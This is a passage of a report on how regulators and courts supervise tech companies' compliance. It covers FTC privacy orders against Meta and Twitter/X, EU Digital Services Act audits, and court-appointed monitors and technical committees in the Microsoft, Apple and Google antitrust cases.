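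The FTC has already taken some control over outside assessors in other cases. Its order against the marketing company Herbalife requires the outside auditor to get the agency's approval for its work plan and budget, and lets the FTC dismiss the auditor. After Upromise, a college savings service, submitted assessments that were too narrow in scope, the FTC obtained the right to approve the scope and design of the next one.

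### Yearly audits under EU law

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The companies choose and pay the auditor, as Facebook did under the 2020 order. But the auditor must not have provided other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to provide any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

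The auditor tests whether the company meets the duties in the law itself, such as handling reports of illegal content and explaining decisions to remove posts, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit, so outsiders get a report every year without a records request, although the company may remove confidential information.

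Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits, which appeared in late 2024. Ernst & Young, which had previously been the assessor under Twitter's FTC order, audited Facebook and Instagram. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion even though their auditors had found them compliant with most individual duties. A company that breaks one rule can thus receive the same overall opinion as one that breaks twenty, and readers have to check the conclusions on each duty to tell them apart.

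The audits also share a weakness with PwC's attestations. Many of the law's duties use words such as "timely" and "diligent" without setting a number, so the company tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor can reject a benchmark as too lenient but, with few court decisions to rely on, has little basis for insisting on a stricter one. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating.

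## What the regulator can do when a program falls short

An assessor can report that a program is weak but cannot make the company fix it. Under Meta's 2020 order, the FTC and the Justice Department handle enforcement and can investigate and sue for penalties. The FTC also claims it can rewrite the order, a claim Meta has disputed in court since 2023.

### Investigating under Part XV

Part XV of the order requires Facebook to supply sworn reports, produce documents or send people to testify under oath within 14 days of a written request from FTC staff. Staff can also use most of the tools that parties have in a lawsuit, without filing one or asking a judge. They can put written questions to the company, ask it to admit or deny specific facts, and subpoena outsiders such as app developers. In an ordinary FTC investigation, a commissioner has to sign each compulsory demand, and the company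 can petition the agency to narrow or withdraw it.

Investigators may also pose as consumers or suppliers. They could sign up for Running Partners, the invented feature for runners, or register as developers and see what data Facebook's systems provide. That would test the company's conduct more directly than anything in the published parts of PwC's reports. Interviews are a weaker tool because employees can refuse them or bring a lawyer.

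The evidence that the FTC published in 2023 shows how staff used these powers. Facebook reported in June 2020 that apps people had stopped using could still get their data, and it answered a follow-up demand on 14 July, about two weeks later. Facebook took until 29 October 2021 to answer a broader set of questions dated 1 September. Staff also questioned a witness Facebook had chosen to speak for it, who testified that the company's settings page made it "very clear" that expired apps should get no new data. This testimony helped the FTC argue that Facebook had misled its users.

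### Suing for penalties

When the FTC wants a penalty for a violated order, it refers the case to the Justice Department. If the department doesn't take the case within 45 days, the FTC may sue on its own. In 2025 a judge could award up to $53,088 per violation, with each day of a continuing failure counted as a new violation.

The maximum penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose Facebook broke the order by keeping 100,000 runners' old routes for 90 days. The maximum would be about $4.8 million if each day is one violation, and about $5.3 billion if each runner is one. Judges also consider the harm, the company's good faith and its ability to pay, so the award can be far below the maximum, as it was for Dish Network.

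The penalty process moved fastest when Google breached its Buzz order. Apple's Safari browser blocked most cookies, the small files that advertisers use to recognize a browser, from companies whose sites the user had not visited. It made an exception if the user submitted a form to the company. Google's advertising code submitted an invisible form without the user doing anything, so Safari accepted Google's cookies. Meanwhile, Google was telling Safari users that the browser's default settings would keep them out of its ad tracking.

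Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered the trick, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported it in February 2012. Google agreed in August to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. Google denied liability, and Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented because the settlement allowed that denial. A judge approved the settlement that November over the objections of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

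The FTC could move quickly because it only had to compare what Google told users with what Google's code did. It did not allege that the mandated privacy program had failed, although a program that tested the advertising code might have caught the problem. The settlement added no requirements to the program. The penalty equaled roughly four hours of Google's 2012 revenue, which was about $50 billion.

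### How many people watch the orders

In 2019, Joseph Simons, then the FTC's chairman, told Congress that the agency had about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security. Britain's data protection regulator had about 500 employees. By the end of 2020, the FTC counted about 80 data-security cases since 2002 and about as many general privacy cases. Most ended in orders, which typically last 20 years.

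If only half of those 160 or so cases left an order still in force, there would be two orders for each of the 40 people, who also had to investigate new cases. This ratio is rough because a separate enforcement division also checks compliance, but that division covers every kind of consumer order, including those on false advertising. By Meta's own count, its privacy staff is many times larger than the group of 40. In May 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress that he planned to shrink the whole agency from about 1,300 employees to about 1,100.

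A regulator with a small staff can handle a false statement that a student has documented, but it has much more trouble judging whether a program with tens of thousands of reviews a year works as a whole. For that, it depends on assessors, the company's own reports and insiders who come forward.

### Twitter's two orders

Twitter came under its first order after intruders took control of its administrative tools twice in 2009. One of them guessed an employee's password with automated software and took over other people's accounts, including President-elect Barack Obama's. The order became final in March 2011 and barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about security and privacy. It also required a security program, with an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

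From 2013 to 2019 Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. More than 140 million users provided this information. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, about 3% of its 2021 revenue, for breaking the 2011 order's ban on misleading users. A new order replaced the old one. Like Facebook's, it required privacy and security reviews before launches, incident reports and an outside assessor, but it did not create an independent board committee as Facebook's did.

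Two months later Peiter Zatko filed complaints with the FTC, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. Zatko, a well-known security expert, had been Twitter's head of security from 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. He said that about half of Twitter's employees could access sensitive live systems and that the company did not know where much of its data was. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was false and misleading. He had reason to resent the company, but he had also run the department he described, and he could be prosecuted for lying in his complaints.

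Zatko told a Senate committee that the FTC was "a little over their head" against large technology companies, and that Twitter's managers feared the French privacy regulator more. The assessments required by the 2011 order had continued for a decade, and none had led the FTC to act on the weaknesses Zatko described.

### After Musk bought the company

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, became its only director and dismissed about half the staff within days. On 10 November the press reported that the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, had resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues in an internal message that engineers would have to certify compliance with the FTC's order themselves. The FTC said publicly that it was following events "with deep concern".

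Under Facebook's order, a departing officer could have warned independent directors. Twitter had no independent directors, so its staff could warn only Musk or the government. Over the next three months, the FTC sent the company more than a dozen letters with over 350 demands, according to a report by the Republican majority of the House Judiciary Committee. FTC staff asked about the layoffs, the new paid version of the service, and the outside writers to whom Musk had given the internal records known as the Twitter Files.

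The Justice Department told a court in September 2023 that Twitter had launched its paid service so quickly that staff did not complete the normal privacy and security review. Former employees testified that Musk had ordered them to give outside writers wide access to the company's systems. Longtime security staff instead had an employee run the searches for the writers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in February 2024 that following Musk's instruction would have violated the agency's order and that employees had prevented this.

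Ernst & Young (EY), which Twitter had hired as its assessor, withdrew in early 2023. David Roque, the partner in charge, testified that June that FTC staff had conveyed what result they expected and that the firm had felt pressured. The government denied trying to influence the findings. A negative report would have been weaker evidence against Twitter if EY thought the FTC wanted one. A regulator's power to approve assessors limits a company's influence over them, but it also makes them care what the regulator wants.

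In July 2023 the company, by then called X Corp., asked a federal court in San Francisco to stop the FTC from questioning Musk and to end or change the 2022 order. It argued that the investigation had gone out of control. The court's 2022 judgment, like the one for Facebook, had told the company that it "shall consent" to a new FTC order attached to the judgment, and the two sides read this passage very differently. In November 2023, in *United States v. Twitter, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ruled against X. He said he could not change or end the order because it was the FTC's, and he had only ordered the company to consent to it. He also declined to block Musk's testimony.

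X and House Republicans said that the FTC was pursuing Musk for political reasons. Any regulator would have asked questions after losing its main contacts at a company it had just penalized, and the testimony about the writers' access shows that one of the FTC's concerns was well founded. But the staff had also asked for the name of every journalist who received access and for all internal communications about Musk. They had a stronger case for asking who could see user data than for requesting all those communications.

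The concern now is that the FTC will favor X. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, and in 2025 the FTC under Ferguson was investigating Media Matters, an advocacy group that X had sued over its reports about advertising on the site. The 2022 order lasts until at least 2042 and binds the company's successors. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025. The FTC appears to have neither penalized X under the order nor withdrawn it.

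### The plan to rewrite Meta's order

On 3 May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta to show cause why the agency should not change the 2020 order. It alleged that Meta had not put an effective privacy program in place, as the assessor's report on gaps and weaknesses suggested, and had misled users about expired apps. It also alleged that errors in Messenger Kids had violated the 2012 order and the children's online privacy law.

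The FTC's proposed changes went well beyond repairing the program. Meta would have been allowed to collect data from users under 18 only to provide its services or for security, and could not have profited from that data even after those users became adults. The ban on launches until the assessor cleared the program would have covered modified products as well as new ones, so even a short wait would have been expensive. The FTC also wanted to widen the rules on facial recognition and user consent, and to require Meta to report violations of its own commitments.

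All three commissioners then in office voted to begin the process, but one of them doubted the most prominent proposal, the limits on minors' data. Bedoya (2023) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that the agency's power to modify orders is limited. He thought a change had to be linked to both the original order and the later violations, and he was not sure that this one was. His doubt is reasonable, because faulty contact checks in a chat app for children under 13 have little to do with how Instagram chooses advertisements for 16-year-olds. The launch ban is easier to connect to the assessor's findings, because it would last only until the program was sound.

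The FTC could instead have asked the Justice Department to sue for penalties. It did not explain its choice, but changing the order had the advantage that the agency both proposes the change and decides on it. Under its rules, it can hold a hearing or assign one to an administrative judge if the facts are in dispute. It must find that changed facts, changed law or the public interest requires the change, and the company can appeal to a federal appeals court. However, this route brings in no money for past violations. Ferguson (2025) also stressed in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that modification does not enforce anything, because only a court can compel a company to obey an order.

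The FTC's rules give a company 30 days to answer an order to show cause, but Meta took almost 11 months. The FTC's list of filings in the case, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), shows six orders extending the deadline before Meta responded on 1 April 2024. FTC staff did not oppose several of Meta's requests for more time, so Meta was not solely responsible for the delay.

### Meta's defenses

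Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC change orders it has issued under Section 5. Meta called the agency's 2023 proposal a political stunt, but it also made more substantial legal arguments. The FTC rejected four of them in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, issued on 10 January 2025.

Meta argued that the provision covers only orders issued after a hearing, which would exclude consent orders because they settle a case without one. The commissioners answered that the power extends to any order "made or issued" under Section 5. If consent orders fell outside that section, they said, the FTC would have no authority to issue them.

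FTC rules require a settlement agreement to state that the resulting order can be changed like any other. Facebook's 2011 agreement, which led to the 2012 order, included this statement, but the 2020 documents did not. At a November 2024 hearing, according to the FTC's transcript (2024), Meta's lawyer James Rouhandeh said that one had to assume the omission was intentional. The commissioners replied that the statement only notifies a company of a power the agency already has by law, and that the 2011 agreement was still in effect because the 2020 order had modified the 2012 order.

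Only courts can enforce FTC orders, and Meta said the agency was punishing it for violations and calling that something else. The commissioners answered that they were deciding what Meta should do in the future and would not penalize it for past conduct.

Meta said it had paid $5 billion to settle, and that the deal would be worthless if one side could rewrite it. The commissioners replied that the FTC acts for the public as well as being a party, and can change an order only after meeting a legal standard. The release Meta received in the settlement still covers the same claims.

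Meta's best argument is that its order lacks the sentence about later changes. Rouhandeh told the commissioners that changes in earlier settlements had been "more technical corrections", Insurance Journal (2024) reported. The commissioners listed several consent orders that the FTC had reopened over a company's objections, some from the 1960s and 1970s, but acknowledged that those companies had signed orders containing the sentence. Meta would apparently be the first company to have an order without it rewritten over its objections.

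The commissioners put off deciding whether the facts justified changing Meta's 2020 privacy settlement. Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner about to become chairman, agreed that Meta's arguments failed, so the decision to reject them had support beyond the outgoing Democratic majority. Swift (2025), in *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*, thought that sanctions might still be years away even if the FTC won in court.

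### Which court, and which order

Within weeks of the order to show cause, Meta also asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, to stop the FTC. On 27 November 2023 he held that he lacked jurisdiction because he did not regard the FTC order attached to his judgment, which contains the compliance program, as his own. Hixson had given much the same reason eleven days earlier.

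Two days later Meta filed a separate suit claiming the FTC's procedure was unconstitutional, partly because the agency acts as both prosecutor and judge. Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the FTC in March 2024. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Second Bid to Thwart FTC's Change to Privacy Pact* (2024) reported his view that the proceeding served the public interest if the agency was right that Meta was putting privacy at risk. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that Meta was unlikely to win on its constitutional claims. It rejected Meta's comparison of the order to a bargain because "there is no contract", only an administrative order.

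In Meta's appeal from Kelly's ruling, another panel of the same appeals court took a different view of the documents. Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, wrote that the court's 2020 order was "essentially a contract", so the judges asked what a reasonable party would have thought it included. The documents gave mixed evidence. The attachment carries the FTC's name and docket number, but its first finding is that "This Court has jurisdiction over this matter."

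On 16 May 2025 the panel held that the attachment was part of the court's order, and sent the case back to Kelly. The judges relied on the opinion Kelly wrote when he approved the settlement. In it he praised the court's order for defining key terms and setting deadlines, all of which were in the attachment. He also warned Facebook that he would impose a harsher penalty if it violated the attached order. He would have had no reason to write this if he thought those terms had no force as a court order.

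The panel decided only that Kelly had jurisdiction over both documents, and left Meta's claims for him to consider. Some readers went further, including the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*, which concluded that the court could now enforce the order but the FTC could not change it. But a court can have power to enforce an order without being the only body that may change it.

Meta renewed its request to stop the FTC from reopening its order against the company. The government opposed the request in April 2026, arguing that Meta had negotiated "against a statutory backdrop" that lets the agency modify its orders, subject to later court review, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The Trump administration was defending a case that Democrats had begun, which makes Meta's charge of a political stunt harder to sustain.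 The revised order might now stop Meta from using minors' data to train AI as well as to target advertisements, according to Yuan and Swift's *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026, two years after the FTC's own hearing, Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that only the judge's court had jurisdiction over the settlement. No later ruling appears to be public.

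### What the dispute has cost the order

The 2020 order, including the FTC's powers under Part XV, has stayed in force throughout the dispute, which has delayed only the FTC's attempt to make the order stricter. That delay has lasted three and a half years of the order's 20-year term, long enough for a user who was 15 when the FTC proposed to protect minors' data to turn 18 before the November 2026 hearing.

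The delay may also have weakened the FTC's other option, a suit for civil penalties, which the government generally has five years to file. By November 2026, more than five years had passed since the Messenger Kids errors, the expired-apps error and the six months covered by Protiviti's first report. Companies under investigation often agree to pause this time limit, and Meta may have done so privately. If it did not, the government can now seek penalties only for later violations. In a penalty case, each extra day of a violation can add to what a company owes, while a company resisting a change to its order pays its lawyers and avoids the new restrictions in the meantime.

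The appeals court's ruling also carries a risk for Meta. If the compliance program is part of a court order, a serious breach could be contempt of court. The government could then go to Kelly without starting a new lawsuit, though it would need clear and convincing evidence. It could also ask him to tighten the program himself, but he would probably want proof that circumstances had changed significantly since 2020. The ruling does not bind the court in California where X's order originated, so orders with almost the same clause may have different legal effects in the two places.

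The FTC could avoid this argument in future settlements by including the sentence from the 2011 agreement that says the agency can change the order later. Companies might ask for a smaller penalty or milder terms in return. When an existing order lacks the sentence, a critical assessment gives the FTC something to investigate and perhaps grounds for a lawsuit. The courts have yet to decide whether the agency can also use the assessment to tighten the program over the company's objection.

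## Monitors and technical committees in antitrust judgments

In an antitrust case, the government or a private company that won can take a suspected breach to the judge who issued the judgment, without filing the new lawsuit that FTC penalties require. The judge can also appoint outsiders to watch the company. Courts usually call a single outsider a monitor and a group of engineers or other specialists a technical committee. The company usually pays them, as Meta pays its assessor, but it cannot choose them alone or dismiss them, and they report to the plaintiffs or the court.

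### Contempt of court

A company that disobeys a court order can be in civil or criminal contempt. Civil contempt forces the company to obey or to compensate those it harmed by disobeying. The party that won the order must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company broke a specific term. Good intentions are no defense, but a judge should not find contempt if there was a fair ground of doubt about what the order required. The judge can fine the company for each day it continues to disobey, award compensation or tighten the order.

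Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was willful, and prosecutors usually bring the case.

Because executives can also be held in contempt, the Microsoft and Google judgments require every officer and director to sign a statement each year that they have read the judgment, agree to obey it and understand that violating it may lead to a contempt finding. These statements make it hard for an executive to claim later that he did not know the rules, but the signers do not certify that the company is complying, as Zuckerberg does in his certifications.

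### Microsoft's technical committee

In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by restricting how computer makers could promote rival web browsers. Microsoft settled with the Justice Department and nine states, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the settlement as a consent judgment on 12 November 2002. The judgment barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers for promoting rival software and required it to disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their products work with Windows.

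The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) provided for a compliance officer inside Microsoft and a technical committee of three software experts. The plaintiffs chose one expert, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Members could not work for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before they served or the two years after. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case*, the company's archive of the litigation, lists Harry Saal and Franklin Fite as the first two nominees.

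Microsoft had to give the committee a permanent office on its campus in Redmond. Members could interview Microsoft employees, inspect documents and equipment, study the company's source code, and hire staff. Microsoft paid for all of this and could avoid paying a bill only by persuading the court that it was unreasonable.

Microsoft's compliance officer briefed executives, collected their yearly statements and had 30 days to resolve each outside complaint. A separate judgment, for states that had refused to settle, added a committee of the company's directors. The officer reported to both that committee and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, according to Microsoft (2002). This gave the officer a clearer route to the board than the 2020 order gives Meta's compliance officers.

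The technical committee reported to the plaintiffs every six months and had to tell them immediately if it suspected a violation. But its members could not speak publicly or testify, and the plaintiffs could not use its findings as evidence in an enforcement case. These restrictions probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk openly, but they also meant the plaintiffs would have needed their own evidence to prove any violation.

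### Testing Microsoft's documentation

Most office PCs ran Windows and exchanged messages with servers, the central computers that store files and check passwords. A rival that sold servers needed to know the communication protocols, the rules for these messages. The judgment required Microsoft to license its protocols to rivals, and Microsoft had to document them.

*Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Some contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which stand to gain from close supervision of Google, so their praise for the Microsoft committee calls for some caution. The facts about the committee's work come largely from court filings.

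Microsoft expected to finish the documentation in nine months. It assigned 10 employees at the start and had about 800 people on the work by late 2008. The technical committee and its staff grew from three people to 40 by 2006.

The engineers checked the documentation against the messages Windows actually sent. The Troika project, launched in 2005, used parsers, which are programs that read recorded network traffic according to the rules in Microsoft's documents. If a document described a message as a user name followed by a two-digit code, but the real message contained a four-digit code, the parser would fail to interpret it, and the engineers would know the document was wrong. The committee logged such errors for Microsoft to correct. It eventually wrote some of the corrections itself, and Microsoft adopted some of those without change.

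The same method would work for Running Partners, the invented feature for runners. An engineer who recorded which systems received the routes and compared that list with the Privacy Review Statement would find the forgotten database even if no manager had mentioned it.

The committee also developed tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before their release. Meta's assessor, by contrast, may not see the review of a new feature until weeks after the launch.

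Microsoft eventually admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the "complexity, cost, and duration" of the documentation work, and it agreed to rewrite the documents. Kollar-Kotelly changed the judgment on 7 September 2006 (the date given in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Second Modified Final Judgment*, 2009) and extended the protocol terms by two years. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, Microsoft also had to make a senior executive, Bob Muglia, available to update her on the project at court hearings. This gave him a strong reason to learn the cause of any delay beforehand.

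In January 2008 the judge extended most of the other terms to November 2009 because of Microsoft's slow progress, but said that the extension was not a sanction. Microsoft later agreed to another 18 months. The judgment expired on 12 May 2011, after eight and a half years instead of the planned five. The original text allowed one extension of up to two years for "willful and systematic violations", but the judge never made that finding or held Microsoft in contempt.

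The committee's work shows that direct access can reveal problems that a company's own reports miss. Microsoft could truthfully report that it had published thousands of pages of documentation, but only someone who tested those pages against real traffic could tell how many were wrong.

### The browser screen that disappeared

Microsoft supervised its own compliance with a commitment it made to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Commission had objected to Microsoft tying Internet Explorer to Windows. In December 2009 Microsoft agreed to show European users a screen for choosing a browser, and the Commission made this commitment binding until 2014. Microsoft began offering the screen in February 2010, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Fined for Violating Browser Choice in Europe* (2013).

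The browser choice screen was missing from Windows 7 Service Pack 1 from May 2011 until July 2012, and 15 million users did not see it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). In December 2011, Microsoft told the Commission in its annual report that it was complying. The Commission learned of the problem the following summer. Microsoft then acknowledged it, blamed a technical error and said it had believed its report was accurate.

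The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in March 2013, or about €37 for each user who missed the screen. The law firm Jones Day (2013) calculated that this was 1.02% of the company's worldwide turnover. The legal maximum is 10%, or about €5.5 billion. The Commission treated Microsoft's admission and cooperation as reasons for a lower fine.

Anyone who set up a new European PC with the service pack could have found this fault without source code, because the screen never appeared. If Microsoft's explanation is true, its report was honest but wrong, apparently because the company relied on its plan to distribute the screen and did not check enough machines. A signed certification would not have helped, because the signer would have believed it.

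In an earlier case, the Commission ordered Microsoft to pay for an independent trustee with his own access to its staff and source code, but an EU court struck down that arrangement in 2007. For the browser screen, the Commission relied mainly on Microsoft's reports.

### Apple and Michael Bromwich

Apple's monitor in the e-books case had a different task, which was to assess whether the company's antitrust policies and training were adequate. According to *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al* (Cote, 2015), a 2013 trial showed that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the retail price of e-books. Judge Denise Cote issued an injunction on 5 September 2013. On 16 October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer and former inspector general of the Justice Department, as monitor for two years.

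Apple objected almost immediately. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and he hired an antitrust lawyer at $1,025 an hour. His first bill, for about two weeks, came to roughly $138,000. At that rate, two years would have cost about $7 million, or less than two hours of Apple's 2013 profit. Apple's stronger complaint was that Bromwich quickly sought interviews with top executives and directors, although the injunction gave Apple 90 days to revise its policies before he reviewed them. Apple argued that he was investigating the company beyond his assignment and that his fees gave him a personal interest in prolonging the work.

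In January 2014 Cote refused to remove Apple's monitor. The federal appeals court in New York also declined to suspend his work, but Sheedy (2014), in *Apple Gets Half A Loaf Of Bread In "Losing" Appellate Challenge*, noted that the court's one-page order should limit his demands. It allowed him to ask only for documents and interviews relevant to his assignment.

The same appeals court decided on 28 May 2015 that Bromwich could stay, but Judge Dennis Jacobs criticized him for filing a sworn statement that supported the government in the dispute over his removal. Roberts (2015), in *Appeals court scolds Apple monitor, but does not remove him*, called the court's words harsh. When a monitor takes one side in a dispute, the company has a reason to treat him as an opponent and is less likely to answer him honestly. Still, Bromwich had to answer accusations that Apple had made in court about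 his conduct.

Bromwich delivered his last report, *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, on 5 October 2015. The Justice Department then told Cote that Apple had put meaningful antitrust policies and training in place, although it had never developed a cooperative relationship with the monitor. The department did not ask for an extension, and the monitorship ended that month.

Bromwich's work probably improved the training, but he had little way to show that Apple's executives would behave differently in their next negotiation. In 2021 a court issued an order against Apple over the App Store, this time without appointing a monitor, and the judge later found that Apple had deliberately violated it.

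### Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of the App Store. Apple took up to 30% of what people spent inside apps and barred developers from telling users about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in northern California, ordered Apple to let developers include links and buttons to outside payment pages.

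The order took effect in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple immediately filed a notice that it had complied. Developers could now add a link, but Apple would charge them up to 27% of what users bought through it. Apple also restricted the link's placement and appearance, and showed users a full-screen warning when they tapped it. A developer who paid 27% to Apple and a few percent to a card processor would save nothing. By a hearing in May 2024, only 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

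Epic complained to Gonzalez Rogers, who held hearings and ordered Apple to produce its internal documents on the decision. The documents showed that Phil Schiller, who oversaw the App Store, had argued against charging a commission on the links and raised concerns about complying with the order. Apple's finance executives favored a commission, and chief executive Tim Cook sided with them. Alex Roman, a finance vice president, had testified that Apple did not settle on its fee until January 2024, but the documents showed that it had made the main decision in July 2023.

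On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt. She found that it had willfully violated the injunction and that Roman, a senior executive, had given false testimony (A&O Shearman, *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple*, 2025). She barred Apple from charging any commission on purchases through outside links and referred the company and Roman to federal prosecutors to decide whether to pursue criminal contempt.

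Apple appealed, but the appeals court in San Francisco refused to suspend the new terms while it considered the case. In December 2025 it upheld the contempt finding but ruled that the complete ban on commissions went too far, because civil contempt is meant to secure obedience and a permanent ban looked more like punishment. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider a reasonable fee.

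Engineers would have added little here because Apple had publicly announced the 27% fee and the warning screen. The documents showed why Apple had chosen them, and that an executive in a position to judge had warned against doing so. A monitor with Bromwich's powers might have found the July 2023 decision before the links launched, if his assignment covered the injunction and Apple did not withhold the documents as legal advice. Without a monitor, the process took 15 months from Apple's notice to the contempt finding and depended on a wealthy opponent willing to keep paying lawyers.

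Schiller had more authority than most compliance officers, but he still lost the argument inside Apple. His objection mattered later because it was in writing and a judge could order Apple to hand it over.

### Google's search judgment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. On 2 September 2025 he required Google to share some of its search data with rivals and supply them with search results, under the supervision of a technical committee. He rejected the government's harshest proposals, including a forced sale of the Chrome browser. The final judgment, entered on 5 December, took effect 60 days later and lasts six years.

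Mehta's committee resembles Microsoft's but is stronger in several ways. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) provides for five members. The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google choose one each, and those three members choose the other two. Their fields of expertise include artificial intelligence, economics and privacy as well as software. Members can study Google's source code and algorithms, and they must report every three months for the first three years.

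The judge may receive reports from Google's committee as evidence when a plaintiff tries to enforce the judgment, though members still do not have to testify. The Microsoft judgment forbade the use of such reports as evidence. If Google disputes a bill, it must put the money in escrow, a protected account, until the dispute is over. Failing to pay promptly violates the judgment.

Google must also appoint a compliance officer whom the plaintiffs approve, and make a senior business executive available to update Mehta, much as Muglia updated Kollar-Kotelly.

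Mehta declined to include a general ban on circumventing the judgment because he considered it too vague for an injunction, according to the ruling reproduced by Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*. Vagueness also defeated the FTC's order against LabMD. The committee must tell the plaintiffs if Google appears to be circumventing the judgment's purposes, but the plaintiffs can obtain a contempt finding only if Google has broken a specific term. If Google follows the letter of the judgment but defeats its purpose, the plaintiffs could have a critical report but no remedy, unless Mehta changes the terms.

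Arnao and colleagues expect Google to try this. They cite its response to a European decision that required it to offer Android users a choice of search engines. Google made rivals bid for places on the choice screen, and the auction favored the engines that earned the most from each user, some of which were of poor quality. They also note that France's competition authority fined Google over its commitments to news publishers, partly for failing to cooperate with the monitoring trustee.

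### How far the search committee has got

Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026. According to PYMNTS, the Justice Department had recommended Tammy Savage, who chairs the committee, while the states chose Gerry Campbell and Google chose John Abowd, a professor. The two sides then disagreed about the job, with Google wanting part-time members and pay closer to that of expert witnesses in the case. The members signed their agreements and began work on 30 March, 16 weeks after Mehta entered the judgment.

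The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, describes a slow start. On 2 April the plaintiffs passed on the committee's request to interview a Google employee who knew the company's security standards. A month later, Google had not identified such an employee to the plaintiffs. Google produced its first draft of the agreement on access to source code on 14 April, but the agreement was still unfinished in May, so the committee could not yet read the code it was supposed to check. The report is the plaintiffs' account, but it also records some cooperation. Google produced some documents about its existing contracts within four days of the committee's demand for them on 27 April.

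Mehta later approved the committee's last two members, Yale professor Dirk Bergemann and technology executive CJ Saretto, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. May's (2026) *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* reports that in June Mehta said Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that future disputes could be resolved quickly.

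By mid-August the two sides were still settling the terms for committee members and staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed jointly with Google and the states on 14 August, proposed that staff, like members, should not have to testify about their work. The parties were still discussing who would cover staff members' legal costs. They also proposed barring members and staff from working for listed companies, including Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, until a year after they leave. The rule would reduce the risk that an engineer will favor a future employer, but it may deter good candidates, because many of the best jobs for search and AI specialists are at those companies.

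The plaintiffs expected rivals to start receiving data in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Mehta allowed for about a year of preparation when he set the six-year term. Both sides have appealed, so the duties could still change. It is therefore too early to say whether the committee has caught anything that Google's own reports missed.

### The committee in Epic v. Google

Epic also won a case against Google, in which a jury found in December 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to change its Play Store, for instance by letting in rival app stores and giving them access to its catalog of apps. A three-person technical committee oversees the changes and helps resolve technical disputes. Epic and Google choose one member each, and those two choose the third, according to the International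 Bar Association's *Epic v Google*. Each company pays the member it chose and half the cost of the third.

Google fought the order until October 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to block it. The next month Epic and Google announced a settlement and asked Donato to change the order (Fortune, 2025). At a hearing in January 2026, he asked whether it was a "sweetheart deal" that served the two companies at the expense of the wider market (Bloomberg Law, *Google Antitrust Accord Over Its App Store Meets Skeptical Judge*, 2026). He allowed more time for talks but insisted that Google keep complying. Epic told him that the technical committee was operating (Hollister, 2026).

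The settlement exposed a weakness in the committee's design. Epic and Google choose all its members, directly or indirectly, and no regulator is a party to the case. This works while the two companies are opponents, because each has reason to report the other's failures. Once they settle, other developers and app users have nobody on the committee to press their interests.

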